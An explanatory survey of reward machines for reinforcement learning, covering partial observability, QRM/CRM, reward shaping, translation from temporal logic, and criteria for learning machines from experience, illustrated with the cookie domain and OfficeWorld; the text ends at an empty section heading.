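# Learning reward machines for partially observable reinforcement learning

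## Acting on incomplete information, and what a reward machine is

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that reads events as an agent acts and outputs the agent's reward. The idea dates from 2018 and grew out of a practical observation. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reward Machines*, somebody has to program an agent's reward, so there is little reason to hide the program from the agent. An agent that is told its task has two stages may learn the task faster than one that only receives a number after each move. Much the same group found another use for the machine in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019). They had the agent learn the machine from its own experience, in environments it could only partly see, and used the machine's current state as the agent's memory.

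### Learning from reward

Both uses belong to reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) define it as the problem faced by an agent that learns how to behave by trial and error in a changing environment. The agent can be any robot or program that chooses actions.

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent picks an action a in the current state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward r. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

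A policy is a rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy that makes the discounted sum of future rewards as large as possible on average:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count more than late ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts about a third as much as one received now. The discounted sum equals the expected total reward if the run had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

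At the start the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. Q-learning, the method on which much of the later work builds, gets by without them. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, its running estimate of the discounted reward that follows if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step it corrects one entry:

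Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference each update removes. In an MDP, the table converges to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Q-learning is called "off-policy" because any policy can produce the experience it learns from. When an environment has too many states for a table, deep Q-networks use a neural network instead, but they lose the convergence guarantee.

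### When the state is hidden

All of this assumes that the agent sees the state s, which it often can't. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in a large office building where many corridors look alike and the sensors sometimes misidentify a T-junction as an L-junction. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases by adding to an MDP a set of observations and a probability ω(o | s) of observing o when the environment is in state s. The agent receives o instead of s. The states still obey the Markov property, but the observations need not, so the latest observation may omit information that affects what happens next.

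Ignoring this can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount, even in an environment with only two states. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, constructed such an environment, in which both states look the same to the agent. The right action is A in one state and B in the other. It gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that could see the state would collect R at every step, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). An agent that always takes the same action collects R at most once, then −R at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 10R and at best −8R, and the gap grows with R. Choosing between A and B with equal probability at every step raises the expected total to zero. An agent that alternates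 between A and B makes at most one wrong move and then collects R forever, for a total of at least 8R. It therefore recovers most of the loss with one bit of memory, which it needs to remember its last action.

Q-learning doesn't solve this problem. If the agent treats observations as states and explores in a fixed way, its Q-values converge, but each one averages over the hidden states behind an observation, weighted by how often the agent visited each one while exploring. The values therefore depend on how the agent explored, unlike in an MDP. Memoryless policies can still do fairly well in many partially observable domains, as Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) note in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. But finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

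The textbook remedy is to act on a belief state: the probability of each environment state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o′. Its new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = ω(o′ | s′) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o′ | a, b)

To compute its new belief in s′, the agent sums the probabilities of reaching s′ from each possible starting state, weighting each by how probable that starting state was. It multiplies this sum by the probability of observing o′ in s′, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new beliefs sum to 1.

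Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares, in which the third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. At first the agent is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities of being on squares 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

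Once the agent has the belief state, no further detail of the past would help it predict the future, and the best policy over beliefs is also the best policy for the POMDP. But the formula for the belief state uses p and ω, which a reinforcement learner doesn't have. The corridor calculation belongs to planning, where the agent starts with a complete and correct model of its world. A learner may not even know how many hidden states there are, and Singh and colleagues objected that methods for estimating the state usually assumed that this number was known in advance.

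### Substitutes for a belief

Learning agents therefore use rougher summaries of the past. The simplest is a window of recent observations. For Atari games, the original deep Q-network took the last four video frames as its input, a technique called frame stacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) points out that this captures nothing outside the window. One of the paper's tests is a T-maze, where a cue at the start of a corridor of length 75 tells the agent which way to turn at the far end. By the time the agent must turn, the cue is no longer in the last four frames. The agent in *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) instead learns which observations to keep, recent or not, and on several T-maze tasks it matched agents with an ideal memory while storing far less.

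A recurrent neural network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each observation. The network doesn't discard observations at a fixed age, but the vector has a fixed size, and the training signal tends to vanish or blow up as it passes back through many steps. Transformers and state-space models now fill the same role in some agents. It is unclear how much of the memory needs training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent units at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. The frozen agents performed about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks, with 47 to 70 per cent fewer parameters to train. But they also cite earlier experiments in which frozen networks failed on counting tasks.

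Another approach is external memory, which is kept outside the policy. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of the 2019 paper, mentions designs that attach such a memory to a neural network, and others that give the agent a small binary memory and special actions for changing it.

A reward machine is also an external memory, unusual in that it has few states, it changes state by fixed rules, and a person can often say what each state means.

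### The cookie domain

The standard example is a small grid world that the 2019 paper introduced. Three rooms open off a hallway. They are orange, green and blue in the 2021 version (yellow, red and blue in the original). There is no cookie at the start, but the orange room contains a button, and when the agent presses it, a cookie appears at random in either the green or the blue room. The agent eats the cookie by reaching it, earns a reward of +1, and can then go back and press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random in one of the same two rooms. In the experiments, each move failed with a probability of 5 per cent, and an episode lasted 5,000 steps, long enough for the agent to eat many cookies.

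This is a POMDP because the agent sees only what is in the room it occupies. From the hallway, it cannot tell whether there is a cookie anywhere.

The agent can get the same observation on a hallway square in two situations that call for different actions. In the first, it has just eaten a cookie in the green room, so no cookie is left and it should go to the orange room and press the button. In the second, it has pressed the button and found the blue room empty, so the cookie must be in the green room and it should go there. A policy that uses only the current observation has to treat the two situations alike, and it will go wrong in at least one. With a model of the environment, the agent could tell them apart by updating its belief, since the probability of a cookie in the green room is 0 after it eats the cookie and 1 after it finds the blue room empty. The agent could also tell them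 apart from a window of recent observations, but only while the window still includes its last visit to a room.

### Events, labels and the machine

A reward machine takes events as input rather than raw observations. Events are yes-or-no facts that the agent can detect. The cookie domain has seven. Four indicate whether the agent is in the hallway, the orange room, the green room or the blue room. The other three indicate whether there is a cookie in the current room, whether the last action pressed the button, and whether the last action ate the cookie.

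The label of a time step is the set of events that are true at that step. If the agent walks into the green room and finds a cookie there, the label is {green, cookie}. A labelling function L takes an observation o, the action a that followed and the next observation o′, and returns the events that are now true. It takes the action and both observations because some events, such as pressing the button, depend on what the agent has just done, not on what the room looks like.

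In this line of work, a person supplies both the list of events and the labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that choosing suitable detectors may be an obstacle to using their method.

Write P for the set of events and 2ᴾ for the set of all possible labels. A reward machine then consists of four things, ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the initial machine state;
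- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U, the state-transition function, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the label;
- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ, the reward function, which gives a number from the same two inputs.

The fuller 2020 definition adds terminal states, which end the task, and lets the machine output a reward function at each step instead of a number. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine that outputs numbers a simple reward machine.

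For the cookie domain, one machine state is enough to get the reward right. Every label leads from u₀ back to u₀, and the output is 1 if the label contains "eaten" and 0 otherwise. Here is a short trace, leaving out steps that merely repeat the previous label:

| Step | What happens | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts in the hallway | {hallway} | u₀ | – |
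| 1 | It enters the orange room | {orange} | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | It presses the button | {orange, pressed} | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | It returns to the hallway | {hallway} | u₀ | 0 |
| 4 | It enters the blue room, which is empty | {blue} | u₀ | 0 |
| 5 | It returns to the hallway | {hallway} | u₀ | 0 |
| 6 | It enters the green room and sees the cookie | {green, cookie} | u₀ | 0 |
| 7 | It eats the cookie | {green, eaten} | u₀ | 1 |
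| 8 | It returns to the hallway | {hallway} | u₀ | 0 |

Every reward in the last column is correct, but the label and machine state are the same at step 5, when the agent should go to the green room, and at step 8, when it should go and press the button. An agent can use a reward machine as memory by choosing its action from both the observation and the machine state, with a policy π(a | o, u), or by keeping one value function per machine state, as the QRM method does. Neither helps with this machine, because u never changes. Toro Icarte and colleagues call it the naive machine and compare it with three- and four-state machines that distinguish the two steps.

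### Two reasons to remember

An agent may need memory because its reward depends on the past or because the state of its environment is hidden. These reasons are easy to confuse because the same kind of machine can help with both.

The main example in the 2020 paper is an office laid out as a grid, where the agent always sees which square it is on. Its task is to pick up coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on any decorations. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office if it has been to the coffee machine first, and 0 otherwise, so the same step can earn different rewards depending on what came before. The reward machine for this task starts in u₀, moves to u₁ when the agent gets the coffee, and gives the reward and stops when the agent then reaches the office. It also stops, without giving a reward, if the agent steps on a decoration. The reward is Markovian over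 pairs of a square and a machine state, though not over squares alone. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, so it cannot, for instance, keep an unlimited count of visits to a square.

In the cookie domain, the reward doesn't depend on history. Given the true state, which includes the cookie's location, reaching the cookie gives a reward of 1 regardless of what the agent did before. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward function. The difficulty is that the agent can't observe the full state. An environment can also combine partial observability with a reward that depends on history. If only every second cookie gave a reward, the agent would have to track both where the cookie might be and whether the next one counts.

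The distinction matters most when an agent has to learn the machine instead of receiving it from a designer. In the office, an agent can tell from the rewards that a one-state machine is too small, because identical steps earn different rewards. In the cookie domain, the naive machine accounts for every reward the agent could ever collect, so any evidence that the agent needs more memory has to come from something else, such as which rooms turn out to contain a cookie.

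## Reward machines written by hand, from 2018

At first, people wrote reward machines by hand, for agents that could see the full state of their environment. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed giving the learner the machine. The learner then knows from the start which events move it between stages of the task and what reward each transition gives, but it still has to learn how the environment responds to its actions.

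The office from the previous section, which later papers call OfficeWorld, was their running example. It is a grid of 12 by 9 squares with two coffee machines, a place to pick up mail, an office, some decorations and four marked squares, A to D. Each of these has an event that is true when the agent is there. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give a short run of the coffee task. The agent starts at (4, 6), steps left onto a coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back to (4, 6), and moves down twice to reach the office at (4, 4). The labels are { }, {coffee}, { }, { } and {office}. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁ at the second label and gives a reward of 1 at the last one.

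The agent stands on (4, 6) twice in this run, and it should go left the first time and down the second. To tell these situations apart, the learner treats each pair of a square and a machine state as a single state. There are 108 squares and two machine states in which the task is still going on, which makes 216 pairs. The pairs form an ordinary MDP, and a policy earns the same expected return in it as in the original task, so Q-learning on the pairs finds an optimal policy. However, at each step Q-learning learns only about the pair the agent was in.

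### One experience, every machine state

QRM gets more out of each step. It keeps a separate value function Qᵤ for each machine state u. After the agent has moved from s to s′, QRM works out what the machine would have done in every one of its states and updates all the value functions:

Qᵤ(s, a) ← Qᵤ(s, a) + α [ δᵣ(u, ℓ) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵤ′(s′, a′) − Qᵤ(s, a) ]

Here ℓ is the label of the step, and u′ = δᵤ(u, ℓ) is the machine state that would have followed u. If u′ ends the task, the term with γ is zero.

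Suppose all values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent wanders from (4, 5) down into the office before it has any coffee. The label is {office}. QRM makes two updates:

- In u₀, where the agent really is, the office has no effect. The machine stays in u₀, the reward is 0, and the value of moving down from (4, 5) stays at 0.
- In u₁, the same step would have completed the task with a reward of 1. The value of moving down from (4, 5) rises from 0 to 0.5.

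If the agent later moves down from (4, 6) to (4, 5), again without coffee, the value of that move in u₁ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The agent is learning the way to the office before it has carried coffee there. With Q-learning on the pairs, it would have learned from the same steps only that going to the office without coffee earns nothing.

The method can learn several tasks at once. In the 2018 paper, the agent had three tasks: deliver coffee, patrol squares A to D in order, and deliver both coffee and mail. Their machines had 4, 4 and 5 states, so QRM kept 13 value functions and updated all of them after each step. An agent that passed the office while patrolling therefore also improved at the two delivery tasks.

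These imagined experiences don't distort the result. The move from s to s′ really happened and would have been just as probable in any other machine state, and the learner has the full machine, so it can compute the reward and the next machine state. Each update is thus a valid Q-learning update on pairs of environment state and machine state, and tabular QRM converges to an optimal policy. This argument requires the agent to see the full environment state. Toro Icarte and colleagues later pointed out that when part of it is hidden, an experience may be possible in one machine state and impossible in another, which biases the updates.

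In their 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues restated the method as "counterfactual experiences for reward machines" (CRM). CRM trains a single value function on the same imagined experiences, with the machine state as an extra input. The two methods are identical when values are stored in a table, but CRM is much easier to program with neural networks because it needs one network instead of one per machine state.

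### Rewards for partial progress

The coffee task gives no reward until the agent has finished it, which makes it hard to learn by trial and error. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. A standard result, due to Ng and colleagues in 1999, gives a safe way of doing so. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, and replace each reward r with

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

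This leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but it is difficult to find a potential that helps. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute one from the reward machine alone. The method treats the machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can choose any label at each step, and calculates the best discounted reward v(u) obtainable from each machine state u. The potential is Φ(u) = −v(u).

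In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, one label is enough to finish from u₁, so v(u₁) = 1. From u₀ it takes one label more, so v(u₀) = 0.9. The potentials are −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for the end of the task, which produces these rewards:

| What happens | Machine state | Original reward | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step without coffee | u₀ → u₀ | 0 | 0.09 |
| The agent gets coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 | 0 |
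| A step with coffee | u₁ → u₁ | 0 | 0.10 |
| The agent delivers the coffee | u₁ → end | 1 | 1 |
| It breaks a decoration before getting coffee | u₀ → end | 0 | 0.90 |
| It breaks a decoration after getting coffee | u₁ → end | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the agent gets a bonus for breaking things, but the added rewards in a run always have the same discounted sum. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9 and nothing more. One that wanders forever without coffee gets 0.09 at each step, for a discounted sum of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. One that delivers the coffee gets 0.9 in added rewards plus the discounted value of the original reward of 1, so delivery is still best. We can't remove the bonus for breaking things by giving that ending a lower potential, because the guarantee requires every ending to have the same potential.

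### What the experiments found

The 2020 paper, published in a journal in 2022, has the fullest set of experiments. Its baseline is ordinary Q-learning, or a neural-network version of it, run on pairs of environment state and machine state. Since the baseline also receives the machine state, any advantage of CRM comes from sharing experience between machine states, not from memory.

The second comparison was a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the reward machine, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that picks which transition to aim for. This method can learn quickly, but each lower-level policy is trained only to complete its own transition. In OfficeWorld, the policy for getting coffee heads for the nearest coffee machine, even when using the other one would make the whole trip shorter.

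Across 60 runs on four OfficeWorld tasks, CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally and clearly outperformed the baseline. The hierarchical method learned faster at first but settled on longer routes. The gap was much wider in a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, where the agent had ten tasks, such as making a bridge by collecting wood and iron and taking them to a factory. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless there because rewards were so rare.

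They also tested the methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, the robot got a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, minus a small penalty for using force. After training, CRM completed 9 laps per episode on average and the hierarchical method about 6. CRM had learned to brake before each turning point, while the hierarchical agent reached it at full speed and overshot. The baseline did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

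The hierarchical method did better on a second robot task, in which the robot had to pass a series of points in order and got the main reward only at the last. CRM's practice of imagining the agent at other stages helped little, because the agent's early steps would not have earned that reward at any stage. The hierarchical method learned to reach the end in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some of the runs where it succeeded.

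With CRM, an agent needs fewer steps, but the extra updates take computing time. For a single OfficeWorld task, the average running time rose from 2.5 seconds with the baseline to 11.9 with CRM. For the ten Minecraft-like tasks together, it rose from 1.3 minutes to 49.2, since CRM simulated every step in every state of every task. On the robot, CRM took about as long as the baseline.

The evidence for shaping is weaker. Camacho and colleagues added shaping to QRM and found a significant improvement in OfficeWorld and the Minecraft-like grid. It didn't help in a third environment, Water World, where the agent moves continuously among bouncing coloured balls and learns with a neural network. In the 2020 experiments with ten Water World tasks, shaping made every method worse. The researchers could not explain the Water World results in either paper.

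The earlier papers also scored agents by discounted reward relative to the best possible, which can make small differences look large. If the best policy finishes a task in 100 steps and another takes 104, the second scores 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 with γ = 0.9, and only 0.41 with γ = 0.8. The 2020 paper switched to average reward per step, which gives the second policy a relative score of 0.96 for either value of γ.

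### From a formula to a machine

Camacho and colleagues acknowledge that the syntax of reward machines may not suit every task. They propose that people write rewards in whichever formal language they like and have a program translate them into reward machines, so that the learning methods need to handle only that one format.

One such language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The operator ◇ means "at some point from now on" and □ means "at every point from now on". The rule "always avoid zombies" becomes □¬near_zombie. LTL normally describes infinite sequences, but a variant called LTLf describes finite ones, so it suits tasks that end.

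A reward specification is a list of pairs, each consisting of a number and a formula. The agent gets the number whenever its trace so far satisfies the formula. Take the pair

1 : ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office)

The formula is true of a trace if the agent gets coffee at some point and is at the office at that point or later. The translation has two steps. The first turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a sequence and either accepts or rejects it. This one needs three states:

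| Automaton state | After {coffee} | After {office} | After any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: no coffee yet | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁: coffee, not yet delivered | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂: delivered (accepting) | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

In the second step, the program turns the automaton into a reward machine by giving a reward of 1 to every transition that ends in an accepting state. On the run from (4, 6), the machine goes through q₀, q₁, q₁ and q₁, and outputs 1 when it moves to q₂ at the office.

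The last row presents a problem, because once the formula is true of a trace, it stays true however long the trace gets, and the machine outputs another 1 at every later step. If the episode doesn't stop at the office, the agent can deliver one coffee and collect rewards forever. To prevent this, Camacho and colleagues' own formula for the task requires that once the agent has had coffee, it be at the office only at the final step of the trace. Any longer trace breaks this condition, so the agent gets the reward once. Their formula also includes □¬decoration.

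If there are several pairs, the program runs their automata side by side and adds up the rewards. The combined machine has at most one state for each combination of automaton states, so two automata with three states each can give up to nine. Translating a single formula can produce far more states. In the worst case, the size of the automaton grows double-exponentially with the formula's length n, like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, though Camacho and colleagues say that existing tools work well in practice.

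The same approach works for regular expressions, for logics whose formulas refer to the past, and for parts of some programming and verification languages. LTLf can't describe everything that a finite automaton can recognise, but a related logic called LDLf can. LDLf's syntax is less intuitive.

### What a finite machine can't express

A reward machine cannot count without limit, though it can count to ten by using a state for each number. Every language that can be translated in this way has the same limitation.

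A reward machine with finitely many states can reward an agent for delivering exactly as many parcels as it collected only if the maximum number of parcels is fixed in advance. Without a maximum, an agent using a machine with n states could collect any number of parcels from 0 to n. These are n + 1 different histories, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. The machine then gives the same rewards for the same deliveries after both histories, even when only one of them should earn the reward.

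The 2018 paper noted that going further would require an external memory, and the 2020 paper suggested using more powerful classes of grammar. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes up that idea with pushdown automata, which are finite-state machines with a stack. The machine can add any number of symbols to the stack but can remove only the top one. For the parcels, it could add a symbol at each collection and remove one at each delivery. Counting reward automata use counters for a similar purpose. Unlimited stacks and counters make learning harder because they have infinitely many possible contents, so a table with one entry per pair is no longer enough.

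Other extensions make machines shorter or more reusable. In 2023, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proposed hierarchies of reward machines, in which one machine can call another as a program calls a subroutine. First-order reward machines use a logic that can refer to objects and their properties, so a designer doesn't have to define a separate event for every object.

### Machines built from plans

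A machine can also be too strict. QRM finds the best policy for the rewards the machine gives, but if the machine requires wood before iron when either order would do, that policy may take an unnecessarily long route. Earlier work had defined the Minecraft-like tasks as fixed sequences, so Toro Icarte and colleagues removed the unnecessary orderings by hand.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, automated the writing of reward machines. The designer describes what each high-level action requires and changes, and a planning algorithm finds the ways of reaching the goal. In their example, the agent can build a bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or from wood and grass at a toolshed. Each option is a partial-order plan, which fixes the order of two actions only where it matters. Since the agent can collect the two materials in either order,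 the two plans cover four complete sequences of actions.

Earlier methods built a machine from one plan. The maximally permissive machine covers every plan, with a state for each partial sequence of results that could still lead to the goal. For the bridge task, that gives nine states, including the goal. After collecting wood, the agent can advance the machine by collecting either iron or grass. Every transition gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal.

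Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good, from every starting state, as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan. This holds because the larger machine permits everything the smaller ones do. Its best policy is also the best for the task itself, provided the planning description includes every step that a shortest solution would use. For example, if the description omits grass, the machine can't allow for a rope bridge.

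They tested this on three tasks: building a bridge, getting gold, and getting either gold or a gem. For each task, they made ten maps of 41 by 41 squares and trained agents for 10 million steps. In all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine earned higher final rewards than the agents trained on single plans did as a group. Agents with the permissive machine also took longer to reach those rewards, especially in the gold-or-gem task, because they had more possibilities to explore.

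On one map from that task, the agent with the permissive machine went for the gem and finished in 60 steps, as did the agent whose only plan was to get the gem. An agent with a plan for reaching gold by a rope bridge needed 63 steps, and one with a plan for an iron bridge never learned to finish. The permissive machine did no better than the best single plan, but the designer didn't need to know which plan was best. Varricchione and colleagues chose maps on which the best plan depended on where the agent started, which favored the permissive machine. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of high-level actions, so the method may not scale to large planning problems.

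### Is a machine easier to get right than a number?

Much of this work assumes that people find it hard to write rewards for tasks with several stages. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), which uses the same pairs of formulas and numbers to keep agents within rules, calls writing such rewards explicitly "cumbersome and unintuitive". *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) adds that users often have to shape the reward by hand as well, and offers its own language, which a program compiles. It seems plausible that "first coffee, then the office" is easier to write as two states than as a formula over grid squares with extra variables for what has happened so far.

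There is little evidence for this beyond its plausibility. Camacho and colleagues, the 2020 paper and Varricchione and colleagues all measure how well agents learn once they have a machine. None of them compares the mistakes people make when writing the same task as a reward machine and as an ordinary reward function. Varricchione and colleagues think that describing a task in stages is often easier than writing a conventional reward function, but they also call writing a reward machine for a non-trivial task "challenging and prone to errors". Later researchers have had language models write the machines, which saves labour but doesn't show that the machines are correct.

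The published examples give some reason for caution. In the 2018 machine for the coffee task, the agent gets its reward on reaching the office with coffee, even if the office square also holds a decoration. The agent would then break the decoration and still get the reward, contrary to the task description. The 2020 version requires "office and no decoration". The omission made no difference in OfficeWorld, where no square holds both, but it would matter on a map where one did. The repeated reward after delivery and the needless order of wood and iron are similar errors, in which the machine specifies a slightly different task from the one described.

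A reward machine makes such errors easier to look for, since a designer can feed it a few traces and see where it gives a reward. But this check only catches mistakes about events on the list. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines don't in general solve the problem of badly specified rewards, because a designer may forget to penalise some side effect. If the list of events for OfficeWorld had left out decorations, no simple reward machine could have penalised the agent for breaking them.

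## 2019: what the machine must remember when the state is hidden

Someone who writes a reward machine by hand starts from the task. In the cookie domain, this leads to the naive machine, which has only one state. That is enough to reward every cookie eaten, but it doesn't help the agent remember anything. In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues set out to have the agent find a more useful machine by itself. The agent acted at random, recorded traces, and then searched for a machine that fitted them.

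Such a search needs a criterion for comparing machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues considered three, each from an older line of research. The search could look for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards, the machine whose best policy receives the most reward, or the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next.

They illustrated the choice with three machines for the cookie domain, which have one, three and four states. All of them output 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise, but they record different things about where the cookie is:

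- The one-state machine is the naive machine and records nothing.
- The three-state machine moves from u₀ to u₁ when the agent presses the button, and from u₁ to u₂ if the agent then finds the blue room empty. It returns to u₀ when the agent eats the cookie.
- The four-state machine also moves to u₁ when the agent presses the button. It moves on to u₂ when the agent sees the cookie in the green room or finds the blue room empty, and to u₃ when the agent sees the cookie in the blue room or finds the green room empty. It returns to u₀ when the agent eats the cookie.

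The differences matter when the agent is back in the hallway, where it can't see into any room:

| What the agent has just done | One-state machine | Three-state machine | Four-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eaten the cookie | u₀ | u₀ | u₀ |
| Pressed the button and not yet looked in either room | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ |
| Pressed the button and found the blue room empty | u₀ | u₂ | u₂ |
| Pressed the button and found the green room empty | u₀ | u₁ | u₃ |

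### The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards

Researchers in automata learning try to recover a finite-state machine from examples of its inputs and outputs. Many machines fit the same examples, and researchers usually choose the smallest. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Giantamidis and Tripakis for learning Moore machines, which are finite-state machines whose output depends only on their current state. For a reward machine, the inputs are labels and the outputs are rewards.

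In the cookie domain, this criterion always selects the naive machine, however much data the agent collects, because the three- and four-state machines reproduce the same rewards but are bigger.

The criterion makes more sense in fully observable environments such as OfficeWorld, where the rewards reveal that a machine is too small. Several groups used it in such environments from 2019 on, as a later section describes.

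### The machine whose best policy earns most

Other researchers judge a machine by how well an agent can act with it, rather than by what it explains. This approach grew out of work on finite-state controllers. Each state of a controller stands for one action, and each observation moves the controller to its next state. The agent in the first section that alternated between actions A and B was using a two-state controller. Researchers first computed controllers from a complete model of the POMDP. In 1999, Meuleau and colleagues learned them from experience by adjusting the controller in whatever direction raised the agent's reward.

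Toro Icarte and colleagues describe reward machines as a generalisation of these controllers. Each state of a reward machine has a whole policy rather than a single action, and the machine changes state in response to events rather than raw observations. This keeps the machine small. The agent needs many different moves to get from the orange room to the blue one, but the policy for u₁ can cover them all.

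By this criterion, no machine for the cookie domain beats the three-state one. In u₀, the agent's best policy is to go straight to the button. In u₁, it is to go to the blue room and eat the cookie if there is one, and in u₂, it is to go to the green room and eat the cookie there. Together, these three policies are optimal for the whole problem. The machine loses information if the agent checks the green room first and finds it empty, because the machine then stays in u₁. But an agent following these policies always checks the blue room first, so this never happens.

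The drawback is that machines are hard to compare. Nine labels can occur in the cookie domain: one for the hallway, two for the orange room (with and without a button press) and three each for the green and blue rooms (empty, cookie present, cookie just eaten). A three-state machine needs a next state for each of the 27 combinations of state and label, which gives 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, possible sets of transitions. To score one machine, the agent has to learn the best policy for it, which is a complete reinforcement learning problem. If the policy turns out badly, the reason may be a bad machine or just too little training.

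Toro Icarte and colleagues considered this criterion desirable, but it seemed to require too many resources to be practical. They suggested looking for efficient ways to apply it.

### The machine that predicts best

The remaining criterion comes mainly from predictive state representations, which Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed in 2002. A predictive state describes the present by the probabilities of possible future observations, rather than the probabilities of hidden states that make up a belief state. This means the agent doesn't need to know what the hidden states are or how many there are.

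The basic unit is a test, a sequence of future actions and observations. Its probability is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. According to *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013), the key idea is that knowing the expected results of all possible tests would mean knowing everything about the system's state. Often a few tests are enough to form a core set, a set of tests whose probabilities determine those of all the others.

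In the cookie domain, suppose that the agent is in the hallway, and leave aside moves that fail. Consider two tests: going into the green room and seeing a cookie, and going into the blue room and seeing a cookie. Their probabilities are:

- 0 and 0 if the agent has just eaten the cookie;
- ½ and ½ if it has pressed the button and not yet looked in either room;
- 1 and 0 if it has found the blue room empty;
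- 0 and 1 if it has found the green room empty.

These four pairs of numbers correspond to the four states of the largest machine. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a predictive state groups histories that give the same predictions for the core tests. Two agents that pressed the button at different times and have since taken different routes don't need to remember those differences if the same pair of numbers applies to both.

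If the environment is a POMDP, each of these probabilities is a weighted average over the hidden states, with the agent's beliefs as the weights. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) uses this relation to compute the predictive state from the belief state. But predictive states can also describe systems that no finite-state POMDP can, so *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) treats them as the broader class.

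A predictive state is a list of numbers, which can take infinitely many values. Toro Icarte and colleagues adapted the idea to a machine with a finite number of states, and required it to predict only one step ahead. One step is enough if the prediction is as good as one made from the whole history. The next observation determines the next label and therefore the next machine state, from which the agent can predict the following step, and it can repeat this for later steps.

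The same principle works without a finite-state machine. In *An Empirical Study on the Power of Future Prediction* (2024), an agent learns a summary of its history by predicting future observations, and a policy network acts on that summary.

### The perfect reward machine

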